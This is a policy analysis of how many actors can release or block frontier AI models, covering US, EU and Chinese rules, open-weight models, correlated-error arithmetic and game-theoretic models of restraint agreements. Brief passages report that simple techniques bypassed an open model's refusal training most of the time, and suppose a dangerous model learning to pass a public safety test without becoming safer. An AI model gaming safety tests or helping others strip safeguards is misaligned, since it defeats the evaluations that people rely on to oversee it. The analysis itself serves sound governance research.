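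None of the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues describe would override stronger state laws. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would override some, but the company promised to rewrite that wording after Politico published the draft in October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, the federal government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so the regulator and a judge would both have to agree to stop a release.

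The vetoes that make a federal safety law difficult to pass have also protected the state laws from federal pre-emption. Removing those vetoes, for example by ending the filibuster, would make both federal restrictions and pre-emption easier to pass. Which of them passed would depend on who held the majority.

### Europe and China

European Union laws usually require the agreement of the Council of Ministers and the European Parliament, and most of the time the European Commission as well. The Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The same bodies would have to agree to repeal the act, so the theory predicts that it will be fairly durable.

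Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model in the EU. The act requires documentation and, for the most capable models, risk assessments and incident reports. The Commission can also evaluate a model and ask its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the European market. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or refusing such a request. In the EU, many parties can therefore veto changes to the rule, but only the Commission can act under it.

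China has fewer obstacles at both stages. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if they offer the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies register such a service before launching it, so chatbots offered to the Chinese public need something close to prior approval. Regulators can also suspend a service that breaks the rules. Few bodies outside the Communist Party's leadership could veto a new rule, so the theory predicts that China could tighten or loosen its requirements quickly.

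Many of the Chinese rules deal with content, including a requirement to uphold "core socialist values". A regulator looking for forbidden political speech could approve a model that helps with cyberattacks. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and don't clearly cover a developer that only publishes weights for users abroad.

| Body or law | Can it stop a release? | What else can it do? |
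|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | Invites developers to share models early |
| US Commerce Department, through export controls | Yes, for models within its reach | Can penalise breaches |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, if the government acts | Evaluations |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Yes, by withholding approval | Evaluations |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Yes, if the government acts | Evaluators inside companies, liability, limits on the pace of progress |
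| California SB 53 | No | Disclosure, incident reports, fines |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Disclosure, incident reports, fines |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | No | Disclosure, with independent audits from 2028 |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Yes, in the EU, backed by fines | Disclosure, evaluations |
| Chinese regulators, under the 2023 measures | Yes, for public services in mainland China | Security assessments, penalties |

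### The gap around open models

Most of the powers to stop a release work best against a company that runs its model on its own servers. The White House framework leaves open models outside its scope, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It relies on voluntary cooperation, so it was never likely to cover advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. US export rules generally exempt information that is already public, so they are a poor tool once a developer has published the weights.

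New legislation might not close the gap. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so an agency would be safer with explicit authority from Congress. If judges also treated publishing weights as speech, the government would have to meet a still higher standard to require a licence.

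In the United States, a developer that only sells access to its model may face more effective vetoes than one that publishes the weights. A law covering both would have to pass Congress and survive in court, while a single developer can decide on its own to publish its weights.

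## How many independent decision-makers are there, and what if they share errors?

In early December 2026, three companies led the public frontier with closed models, whose weights they keep private. At least four other developers had published the weights of strong models, and three authorities had some power to stop a release. How many of these actors matter for a particular danger depends on how capable a model must be to cause it. Actors who tend to make the same mistakes add less risk than the same number of actors who err independently.

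### Who could release what in December 2026

Three companies lead the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is close behind. A less demanding definition of the frontier includes more companies. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten.

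Developers that publish their weights are some months behind the best closed models. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common scale. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

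These dates let us count developers separately for each level of ability. The table also uses scores from the research group Epoch AI, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. By late October, OpenAI and Google had both matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index of general ability.

| Level of ability | First public model at that level | Developers known to have reached it | Can anyone download such a model? |
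|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Anthropic | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot AI | Yes, since 4 November |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | The same four and Amazon | Yes |

If a danger first appears at Fable 5.2's level, one company's caution may be enough to prevent it for a while. If it appears at Fable 5's level, at least five companies would have to be careful, and two of them have already published their models' weights. The number of actors who can release a given ability therefore grows every few months, even if nobody founds a new company. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so outsiders can't be sure how many companies have an ability that nobody has yet released.

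The count also depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October to rely more on private questions and difficult scientific and coding tasks, the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. A regulator using the old index would have concluded that open-weight developers had nearly caught up.

General ability can also be a poor guide to a specific danger. The Chinese developer Z.ai trained its GLM-5.3 model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, GLM-5.3 scores 160, just below the 165 of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The best closed models score 171. Barry concludes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*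 that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so the exact lag is uncertain.

Fewer actors can block a release. The US Commerce Department, the European Commission and China's regulators can each do so in some circumstances, but only within their jurisdictions. Because the US government has not published its voluntary framework, as Conner notes, outsiders can't say exactly which developers face an American veto in practice.

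### How publishing the weights adds decision-makers

A developer that runs its model on its own servers counts as one actor, because it controls who uses the model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and modify them. A criminal group or a state without an AI industry can then use the model at large scale without safeguards, which only the developer could do before. Each user with the necessary skill and hardware becomes a decision-maker.

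Some developers try to limit this by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its protections. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques still bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, but an outside evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI also found weak protections in the earlier GLM-5.2. That model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

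The any-one formula shows how much the extra actors could matter. Suppose 500 groups can run a newly published model, and each has a 0.5% chance of using it to cause a disaster. The developer would be right to think that almost every group is harmless, but the chance that at least one causes a disaster is still 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or 92%. Better evidence about the model's dangers would not lower this chance much, because a group that wants to cause harm would be doing so deliberately, not by mistake.

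Publishing a model's weights also multiplies its good uses. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools for cyber defence, not only a few closed-model companies. Running a large model at scale takes many expensive chips, so far fewer people can do it than can download the model. This may leave governments some influence. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

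Publication also makes other developers' caution less useful. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders at first, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The defenders used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But by September, five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues were describing similar abilities in GLM-5.3. In June, Uren (2026) had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models was already making Anthropic's restraint irrelevant, which goes a little too far given what the defenders found. A developer that withholds a model can still give defenders time, but how much depends on the next developer to reach the same ability.

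### When developers make the same mistake

In the basic model of the unilateralist's curse, each actor's error is independent of everyone else's. AI developers are likely to make some of the same errors because they use many of the same public tests, read the same research and hire from one another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and two of its investors, Google and Amazon, build competing models.

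Developers could share an error by relying on the same public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One plausible reason is that models can learn the answers to public questions during training. Anyone relying on the public benchmarks would then overestimate the same models. If a public safety test had the same flaw, a dangerous model could learn to pass it without becoming safer, and every developer using the test would be too optimistic at the same time.

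A simple way to represent this is to divide each actor's error d into a part m that all the actors share and a part e of its own:

d = √ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · e

Both parts follow a standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between any two actors' errors. The errors are independent at ρ = 0 and identical at ρ = 1. Each actor's error rate does not depend on ρ.

For a given shared error m, an actor correctly holds back from a harmful release if its own part of the error is small enough. The probability of this is F((−V − √ρ · m) / √(1 − ρ)), where V is again the release's true value and F is the normal distribution function. Once m is fixed, the actors' remaining errors are independent, so the chance that all n hold back is this probability raised to the power n. Averaging that chance over every possible m and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one actor goes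 ahead. The table gives this chance for a release with V = −1.

| Number of actors | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 25% | 22% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 30% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 37% | 16% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 43% | 16% |

If the correlation between developers' errors is 0.5, five developers are about as likely to produce a harmful release as three independent ones, and twenty are about as likely as six. Each additional developer still adds some risk unless the errors are identical. The 0.5 figure is illustrative, not a measurement.

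Shared errors make at least one harmful release less likely, but they also make it more likely that several developers will release harmful models together, so the lower chance of a harmful release doesn't show that developers should all use the same safety test. Each of five developers has a 16% chance of going ahead whatever the correlation between their errors, so the average number that do is about 0.8. With identical errors, there is a 16% chance that all five go ahead and an 84% chance that none does. If each release adds about the same amount of harm, shared errors don't reduce the expected harm. They reduce it only if the first release does most of the damage, as it might when a developer publishes the weights of a model that helps people build weapons.

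A shared incentive such as revenue pushes every developer towards release, whereas a shared test that is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient makes their errors more alike without making them more optimistic on average. For five developers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, an incentive that adds 0.5 to each one's estimate raises the chance that at least one makes a harmful release from 41% to 65%. That is higher than the 58% for five developers with independent errors and no such incentive.

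### Why shared errors weaken votes and vetoes

Majority voting reduces errors because members who are right usually outnumber those who are wrong, but it works less well when members tend to be wrong at the same time. In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, Ladha (1992) extended the jury theorem to correlated votes and showed that a majority can still do better than its average member, provided the average correlation is low enough. Ladha connected this with free speech, because people who draw on opposing schools of thought are less likely to make the same mistake.

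In the model above, a majority of five actors approves a release with V = −1 only 3% of the time if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it does so 11% of the time, not much better than a single actor's 16%. Adding more actors can't lower this rate below 8%, because their individual errors cancel out but the shared error remains. With independent errors, a large enough group would almost never approve the release.

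Vetoes lose even more of their advantage when errors are correlated. If all five actors must approve, the chance of a harmful release rises from 0.01% with independent errors to about 1.5% at a correlation of 0.5, a roughly 150-fold increase. That is still far below the 41% risk when any one of them can go ahead, but multiplying the five error rates together would badly overestimate the protection vetoes provide.

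If developers use different tests that are equally accurate, a harmful release becomes less likely when they vote or need each other's approval, but more likely when any one of them can go ahead alone. Different tests are most useful if the developers share the results before deciding, because one developer's test may catch a problem that another's missed.

### Developers and regulators together

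In most real arrangements, several developers can each attempt a release, and one or more regulators can refuse it. Suppose five developers have reached the same harmful ability, and each wrongly decides to release it with probability 0.16. A regulator wrongly approves each application with probability 0.3. These mistakes are independent unless stated otherwise.

Without a regulator, the chance that at least one developer releases the ability is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. If one regulator judges each application independently, each developer has a 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.048 chance of releasing it, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.952⁵, or 22%. The last column is for a good ability, assuming that each developer decides to release it 84% of the time and each regulator approves it 90% of the time.

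| Arrangement | Harmful ability gets out | Good ability gets out |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 58% | over 99% |
| One regulator, judging each application afresh | 22% | over 99% |
| Two regulators, both of whom must approve | 7% | over 99% |
| Two regulators, either of whom can approve | 35% | over 99% |
| One regulator, whose single judgement covers every application | 17% | 90% |

Requiring a second approval does the public little harm here, because if the regulators wrongly refuse a good ability to one developer, the public will probably get it from another. It harms the individual developer more. The two regulators would together refuse 19% of good applications, compared with 10% for one, and a refused developer may lose customers to a competitor whose model is no better.

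The risk of at least one harmful release is 17% if the regulator makes a single judgement for all five applications and 22% if it judges each one afresh, because a single judgement gives it only one chance to make a mistake instead of five. But if that judgement is wrong, every developer that wants to release the ability can do so, and the average number of harmful releases is about 0.24 in both cases. A real regulator would probably fall between the two, because it would assess each model separately but use many of the same tests.

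Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how a rule could miss a whole class of models. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have identified frontier models mainly by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Other companies soon copied its approach of training models to reason before answering. Regulators using the same threshold would all have missed the same models, no matter how many of them had the power to object.

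A regulator can also share errors with the developers it supervises. The 0.3 in the example is the chance that it approves a harmful model after the developer has misjudged it. If the regulator relies heavily on the developer's own tests, a flaw that misled the developer will often mislead the regulator too. If this raises the regulator's chance of wrongly approving the model from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance that the harmful ability gets out rises from 22% to 40%. If the regulator always accepts the developer's evidence, the risk is 58%, the same as without a regulator.

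### When developers can choose their regulator

Adding a second regulator lowers the risk from 22% to 7% if developers need both approvals, but raises it to 35% if they need only one. When one approval is enough, a developer that one regulator refuses can apply to the other. The chance that at least one of them wrongly approves is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, compared with 30% for a single regulator. As in the unilateralist's curse, the most lenient judgement decides, but here the regulators are the ones who can each act alone. With five regulators to choose from, the risk is 51%, close to the 58% with no regulator.

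The calculation assumes that each regulator is as strict as it would be if it were the only one. If regulators compete for developers' business or investment, they may lower their standards, which would raise the risk further.

Whether developers can choose in this way depends partly on how they release a model. A company that sells access from its own servers generally has to satisfy the government of each country where it operates, so approval in one country doesn't let it sell in the others. But weights published legally in one country are soon available nearly everywhere. For a developer that can choose where to publish, governments with different rules are therefore like the pair of regulators where either one can approve.

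Some developers may not need anyone's approval. If two of the five are outside the single regulator's reach, the risk rises from 22% to 39%. Adding a second regulator with authority over the same three developers would lower the risk only to 32%, whereas extending the first regulator's authority to the other two would lower it to 22%.

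## How does the number of parties change the odds of an agreement to hold back?

Where no regulator has authority over everyone, developers or states can still agree to hold back. Nobody can force them to keep such an agreement, so it lasts only if each party prefers keeping it to breaking it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, an early account of this problem for AI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that many companies would like to develop AI more carefully than competition allows, and would if they expected their rivals to do the same. Cooperation is more likely, they wrote, if the companies trust each other, gain a lot by cooperating, lose a lot if nobody cooperates, gain little by cheating and lose little if someone else cheats.

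The number of companies affects most of the factors on that list, though it isn't one of them. How much it matters depends on the kind of harm. An agreement among only some developers is still worth having if each developer's activity adds a little to the danger, but it may be worth almost nothing if one defector can cause the whole disaster.

### When cheating ends the agreement

Suppose n developers hold back and share a profit of 1 equally in every period. Any of them can cheat by rushing ahead, which wins it the whole profit for one period. Restraint then collapses for good, and nobody earns anything more. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of 1 received next period. Keeping the agreement is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth 1, so the developers keep it if

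δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two parties and 0.8 for five. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives it for companies that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Each extra company makes cheating more tempting, because a cheater has more rivals to take business from and a smaller share of its own to lose when cooperation ends.

The minimum δ is higher if the others react slowly. A party that cheats collects the whole profit in each of the T periods before the others respond, so the condition becomes δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)^(1/T).

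| Number of parties | Others react after 1 period | After 3 periods | After 12 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

These thresholds are easier to meet than they look. If a period is a month, ten developers who take a year to notice cheating can still sustain an agreement if they discount the future by less than about 10% a year. If a cheater can take only half of the profit, five developers who react after one period need a discount factor of at least 0.6 instead of 0.8.

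A bigger obstacle in AI is that the agreement may not last long enough for the parties to gain much by keeping it. Ivaldi and colleagues consider a market in which an outside innovator may wipe out the existing companies. If the chance of this is ρ per period, the companies value the future as if their discount factor were δ(1 − ρ). With a 25% chance per period, two parties need a discount factor of at least 0.67 and three need at least 0.89. Four or more can't sustain restraint however patient they are. Any breakthrough that would let one AI developer win outright has the same effect, since the others could no longer punish that developer.

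The threat of punishment also has to be believable. The economist Scott Barrett, who studies environmental treaties, points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) that ending cooperation to punish a cheat also hurts the countries that do the punishing, so they may prefer to forgive the cheat and renegotiate. Two parties can still sustain full cooperation when renegotiation is possible, but three or more may not be able to. Adding a third party may therefore hurt cooperation more than the formula implies.

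When the condition holds, restraint can last once it starts, but it may never start, because everyone racing is also an equilibrium. Ivaldi and colleagues say theory offers little help in predicting which equilibrium an industry will settle on. They think larger groups find it harder to reach an understanding in the first place, though they note that economists have written little about this.

### Treaties that nobody can enforce

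Cooperation in repeated play relies on the threat that one defection will end it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) also has a different model, in which countries choose whether to join a treaty and the members then do whatever is best for them as a group. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

For example, suppose that a party loses 1 unit by holding back, but its restraint gives every party, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. No party will hold back alone, since it would lose 1 and gain 0.3. A coalition of three wouldn't hold back either, because each member would lose 1 and gain 0.9. The smallest coalition that benefits from restraint has four members, who each gain 1.2 and lose 1, for a net gain of 0.2.

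If one of the four leaves, the other three stop holding back and the one that left loses its 0.2, so all four stay. Outsiders get the full 1.2 because they give up nothing. An outsider that joined would be the fifth member and get only 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so it stays out. The stable coalition therefore has four members whether there are five parties or twenty.

| Number of parties | Size of stable coalition | Total gain from the coalition | Total gain if everyone held back | Share achieved |
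|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| 20 | 4 | 20 | 100 | 20% |

Adding parties doesn't break up the coalition, but the coalition then achieves a smaller share of the gain possible under full cooperation. The example assumes that one party's restraint is worth 0.3 to each party, however many there are. If a fixed benefit of 1.5 were instead divided equally among the parties, each of twenty parties would get 0.075 from one party's restraint. The stable coalition would then need fourteen members and would achieve 70% of the possible gain. Adding parties is a much smaller problem in that case, though fourteen of them would have to form the coalition.

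Barrett's own model lets countries choose how much to cut pollution. A paper published by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, applies it to ten identical countries. Without a treaty, each country's net benefit is 3,800. If three sign, they get 4,600 each and the others get 6,200 each. A fourth country would see its benefit fall from 6,200 to 5,600 if it signed, so the treaty stops at three and achieves about 12% of the possible gain. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable treaty can include anywhere from none of the countries to all of them. But when there are many countries, most of them sign only if cooperation would achieve little more than they would have achieved without it.

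Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, credit Barrett and a 1993 paper by Carraro and Siniscalco with the finding that typically only two or three countries join an environmental agreement. They also describe later work by Pavlova and de Zeeuw, which found that large coalitions can be stable when countries differ from one another, but only by including countries that contribute little. A frontier AI treaty signed by a hundred states that have no frontier developer would have the same weakness.

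Weak terms, like low membership, can hide free riding. Barrett explains that in a "consensus treaty," which everyone joins, each party may do too little because nobody could enforce stricter terms. This "broad but shallow" design can still be the better choice when costs fall as more parties take part. If developers all sign a pledge to do roughly what they already planned, the agreement adds little restraint.

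The pessimistic conclusion about numbers also depends on what a party expects the others to do after it leaves. The basic model assumes that they all stay. In the example with twenty parties, suppose instead that a party leaving a coalition of eight expects others to follow until only the stable four remain. It would get 1.2 outside, less than the 1.4 it gets by staying. By the same reasoning, coalitions of twelve, sixteen and all twenty hold together, because a party that left would set off further departures and end up worse off. With five parties, the coalition would still have four members. Grabisch and colleagues report that Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis regard such foresight as a middle course between assuming that nobody will follow and assuming that everybody will.

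### When everyone must say yes

So far the terms have been fixed, and each party has decided only whether to accept them. Parties usually have to bargain over the terms too, and each knows more than the others do about what it would gain or lose. A developer can exaggerate how much a pause would hurt it in order to get a better deal.

Suppose that each party must give up 1 unit of value to join an agreement that is worth between 0 and 3 units to it, with every value equally likely. Only the party itself knows the value. The average is 1.5, so the agreement is usually good for the group. But if each party can refuse and all face the same terms, the agreement happens only if every party values it at more than 1. With n parties, the chance of that is (2/3)ⁿ.

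| Number of parties | Chance the agreement is worth its total cost | Chance that everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 44% |
| 5 | 90% | 13% |
| 10 | 97% | 2% |

The parties that gain most from an agreement could compensate the others, but this gives every party a reason to understate how much it values the agreement. In a large group, one party's answer hardly changes whether the agreement goes ahead, so understating carries little risk and reduces what that party has to pay. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that under general conditions no system of payments solves this problem. When the total cost grows with the group and any party can refuse, the chance of agreement shrinks towards zero as the group grows, even though the agreement is almost certainly worth having. Well-designed payments can therefore slow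 the decline shown in the table but can't prevent it.

A party may also hold out because the others need its consent, even when everybody knows what the agreement is worth. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models a group dividing a fixed sum. A randomly chosen member proposes a split. If too few members accept, a proposer is again chosen at random, and the delay reduces the sum's value.

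With five members and a discount factor of 0.9, each member can expect a fifth of the sum in the next round, which is worth 18% of the sum now. A member will therefore vote for a proposal that gives it at least 18%. Under majority rule, the proposer offers that share to two members, gives the other two nothing and keeps 64%. Under unanimity, it must offer 18% to all four and keeps 28%. The first proposal passes under either rule, so in this model a veto changes how the sum is divided but not whether the group agrees.

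Delay and failure arise when parties can bind themselves to their demands. Suppose each party has a 10% chance of publicly committing itself to a demand that the others can't meet. With five parties, negotiations fail 41% of the time if agreement must be unanimous and about 1% of the time if a majority is enough. With ten parties, they fail 65% of the time under unanimity and almost never under majority rule.

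Majority rule looks far better on these figures, but it needs a body that can make the losing side comply. Rival companies and sovereign states can leave an agreement after losing a vote, and the two members who get nothing in the five-member example would have strong reason to do so. The effect of their leaving depends on what they can do outside the agreement.

### When one defector is enough

If a coalition of four out of twenty parties cuts pollution, total pollution falls by the amount those four cut. Some harms from AI may work the same way, such as fraud that grows with each careless release. But when any one developer can cause a disaster, for example by publishing the weights of a model that helps people make a biological weapon, restraint by nineteen developers doesn't prevent the twentieth from causing it.

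The incentives are different too. Suppose again that a party loses 1 by holding back. Unless every party holds back, a disaster happens and each loses 3. A party that expects all the others to hold back can prevent the disaster by doing the same. It would lose 1 instead of 3, so it holds back, whether there are two parties or two hundred. Free riding, the main obstacle in the treaty models, disappears because a party that defects can't benefit from the others' restraint.

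Trust becomes the obstacle instead. A party that expects somebody else to defect will defect too and save its 1, so universal defection is also an equilibrium. If each of the others holds back with probability r, restraint is worthwhile only if 3rⁿ⁻¹ is at least 1. With one other party, r must be at least 33%. With four others it must be at least 76%, and with nineteen others 94%. Each extra party raises the confidence that everyone must have in everyone else, and a single unreliable party can make restraint pointless for all.

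A private prize for defecting can undermine even this. In the example, holding back leaves a party 2 better off than disaster does. If being the only defector brings a prize of more than 2, a party will defect even if it knows that everyone else would have held back and that its choice causes the disaster. A company might do this if it earns the prize long before the disaster, or if most of the damage falls on other people.

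Real AI risks probably lie between the two cases, because a release by one careless developer may or may not cause a disaster. If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of causing one, the first to stop reduces the total risk from 41% to 34% and the last reduces it from 10% to zero, so even a partial agreement is useful. If each has a 60% chance, the first to stop reduces the risk only from 99% to 97%, while the last reduces it from 60% to zero. In Gan's race among three, restraint by one lab achieved about a quarter of the possible reduction. Such restraint helps least when each of the remaining labs is very dangerous by itself.

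### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, analyse a game in which one firm can create the risk of disaster by itself. Each of two firms chooses how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change its speed at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of this knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk doesn't depend on how far behind the other firm is, so one racing firm is as dangerous as two.

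The firms can avoid all risk by pacing, which means advancing together at speed g. But each is tempted to go faster, because a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where β is smaller than α. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which expresses the danger of racing from the safety threshold as a constant rate of disaster. The last column gives the ranges for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

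| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than that, racing is more profitable for both firms, so they would race even if they trusted each other more. The public might judge racing very differently, since the firms count only their own lost profits.

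In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, and each will pace if it expects the other to. But a firm that slows down alone earns less. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it tries pacing while its rival races, compared with 0.3448 if it races straight away. At a high enough hazard, even a leader whose rival always races does better by slowing down for a while, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

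Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier in this game, as do patience and faster progress on safety. Barrett found nearly the opposite for environmental treaties, where cooperation is often hardest to achieve when it would do the most good, because large gains require harsh penalties that nobody believes would be imposed. A leading firm has reason to avoid a disaster even without penalties, because the disaster would destroy its own business.

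Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that rivals see a firm's new capability only after a fixed lag, when the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that its rival can't erase by racing in response. If the danger is moderate, firms can sustain pacing only when the lag is short enough. In the numerical example, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold, the longest lag that still allows pacing is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Low danger rules out pacing whatever the lag, while high enough danger sustains it at any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms would gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company.

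The game has only two firms, so it can't show the effect of adding a third. If each extra firm cut into the others' profits in the same way, joint racing would become less profitable, and the lower cutoff would fall while the upper one stayed the same. The firms could then either race or pace over a wider range, and the outcome would depend more on what they expect of each other.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models races among any number of firms. In that model, a firm that stops can never restart. Once technology passes a certain level, the last firm still racing would want to stop. The second-to-last firm knows this, so it can stop at that level and expect the last one to follow, and the same reasoning works backwards through any number of firms. All of them stop by that level if they are rational, know this about each other, and see immediately when another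 firm stops. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, two firms may both race forever, which makes disaster certain. Better monitoring doesn't always help at first, because a firm that can quickly confirm its rival's stop may prefer to wait for that before stopping itself.

### Payments, thresholds, penalties and inspections

In the treaty example with five parties, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 0.3, the four members of the stable coalition could pay the fifth party to join. Joining would leave the fifth party 0.7 worse off, but its restraint would be worth 1.2 in total to the other four, so all five would gain if each member paid it 0.2. Each of the original four would then have 0.3, but could get 1.2 by leaving if the others kept to the agreement, so payments work only if something else stops the payers from leaving.

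Barrett reaches the same conclusion about treaties in general, and writes that payments by themselves have almost no effect on how much cooperation countries can enforce. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, brought in more countries by paying poor ones, but the rich countries then needed a reason to keep paying. Grabisch and colleagues give an example in which charging countries for leaving makes a larger coalition stable.

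Under a minimum-participation clause, an agreement takes effect only when enough parties have joined. If the clause requires all five, each party knows that refusing would leave it with nothing instead of 0.5, so it joins. The clause makes every party decisive, as in the case where one defector is enough. It also gives every party a veto, which brings back the holdouts and hidden information that make unanimity difficult in large groups.

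The clause is harder to believe when there are more parties. If one of five refuses, the other four give up only 0.2 each by sticking to the clause. If one of twenty refuses, the other nineteen give up 4.7 each, so they will be tempted to drop the clause and go ahead with the agreement, which would give the one that refused its free ride. For AI, it may make more sense to name the essential parties than to count them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, holds that no agreement would be viable without both the United States and China.

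Penalties on outsiders deal with free riding more directly. In the example, leaving a coalition of five or more saves a party 0.7, so a penalty above 0.7 makes everyone stay, whatever the number of parties. The Montreal Protocol included a threat to restrict trade with countries that didn't join. Once enough countries had joined, each of the rest wanted to join. If such a threat works, the countries making it lose nothing, because they don't have to carry it out.

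The threat was believable mainly because members had their own reason to restrict trade. Without restrictions, production of the banned chemicals would have moved to countries outside the treaty. Many other problems don't give members such a reason. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty may be neither credible nor legitimate.

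For AI, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies allow AI services into their markets only if the services meet safety standards that inspectors can verify. This could pressure a developer that needs customers in those markets, but it would have little effect on a developer that gives its weights away or a state that wants the technology for its armed forces.

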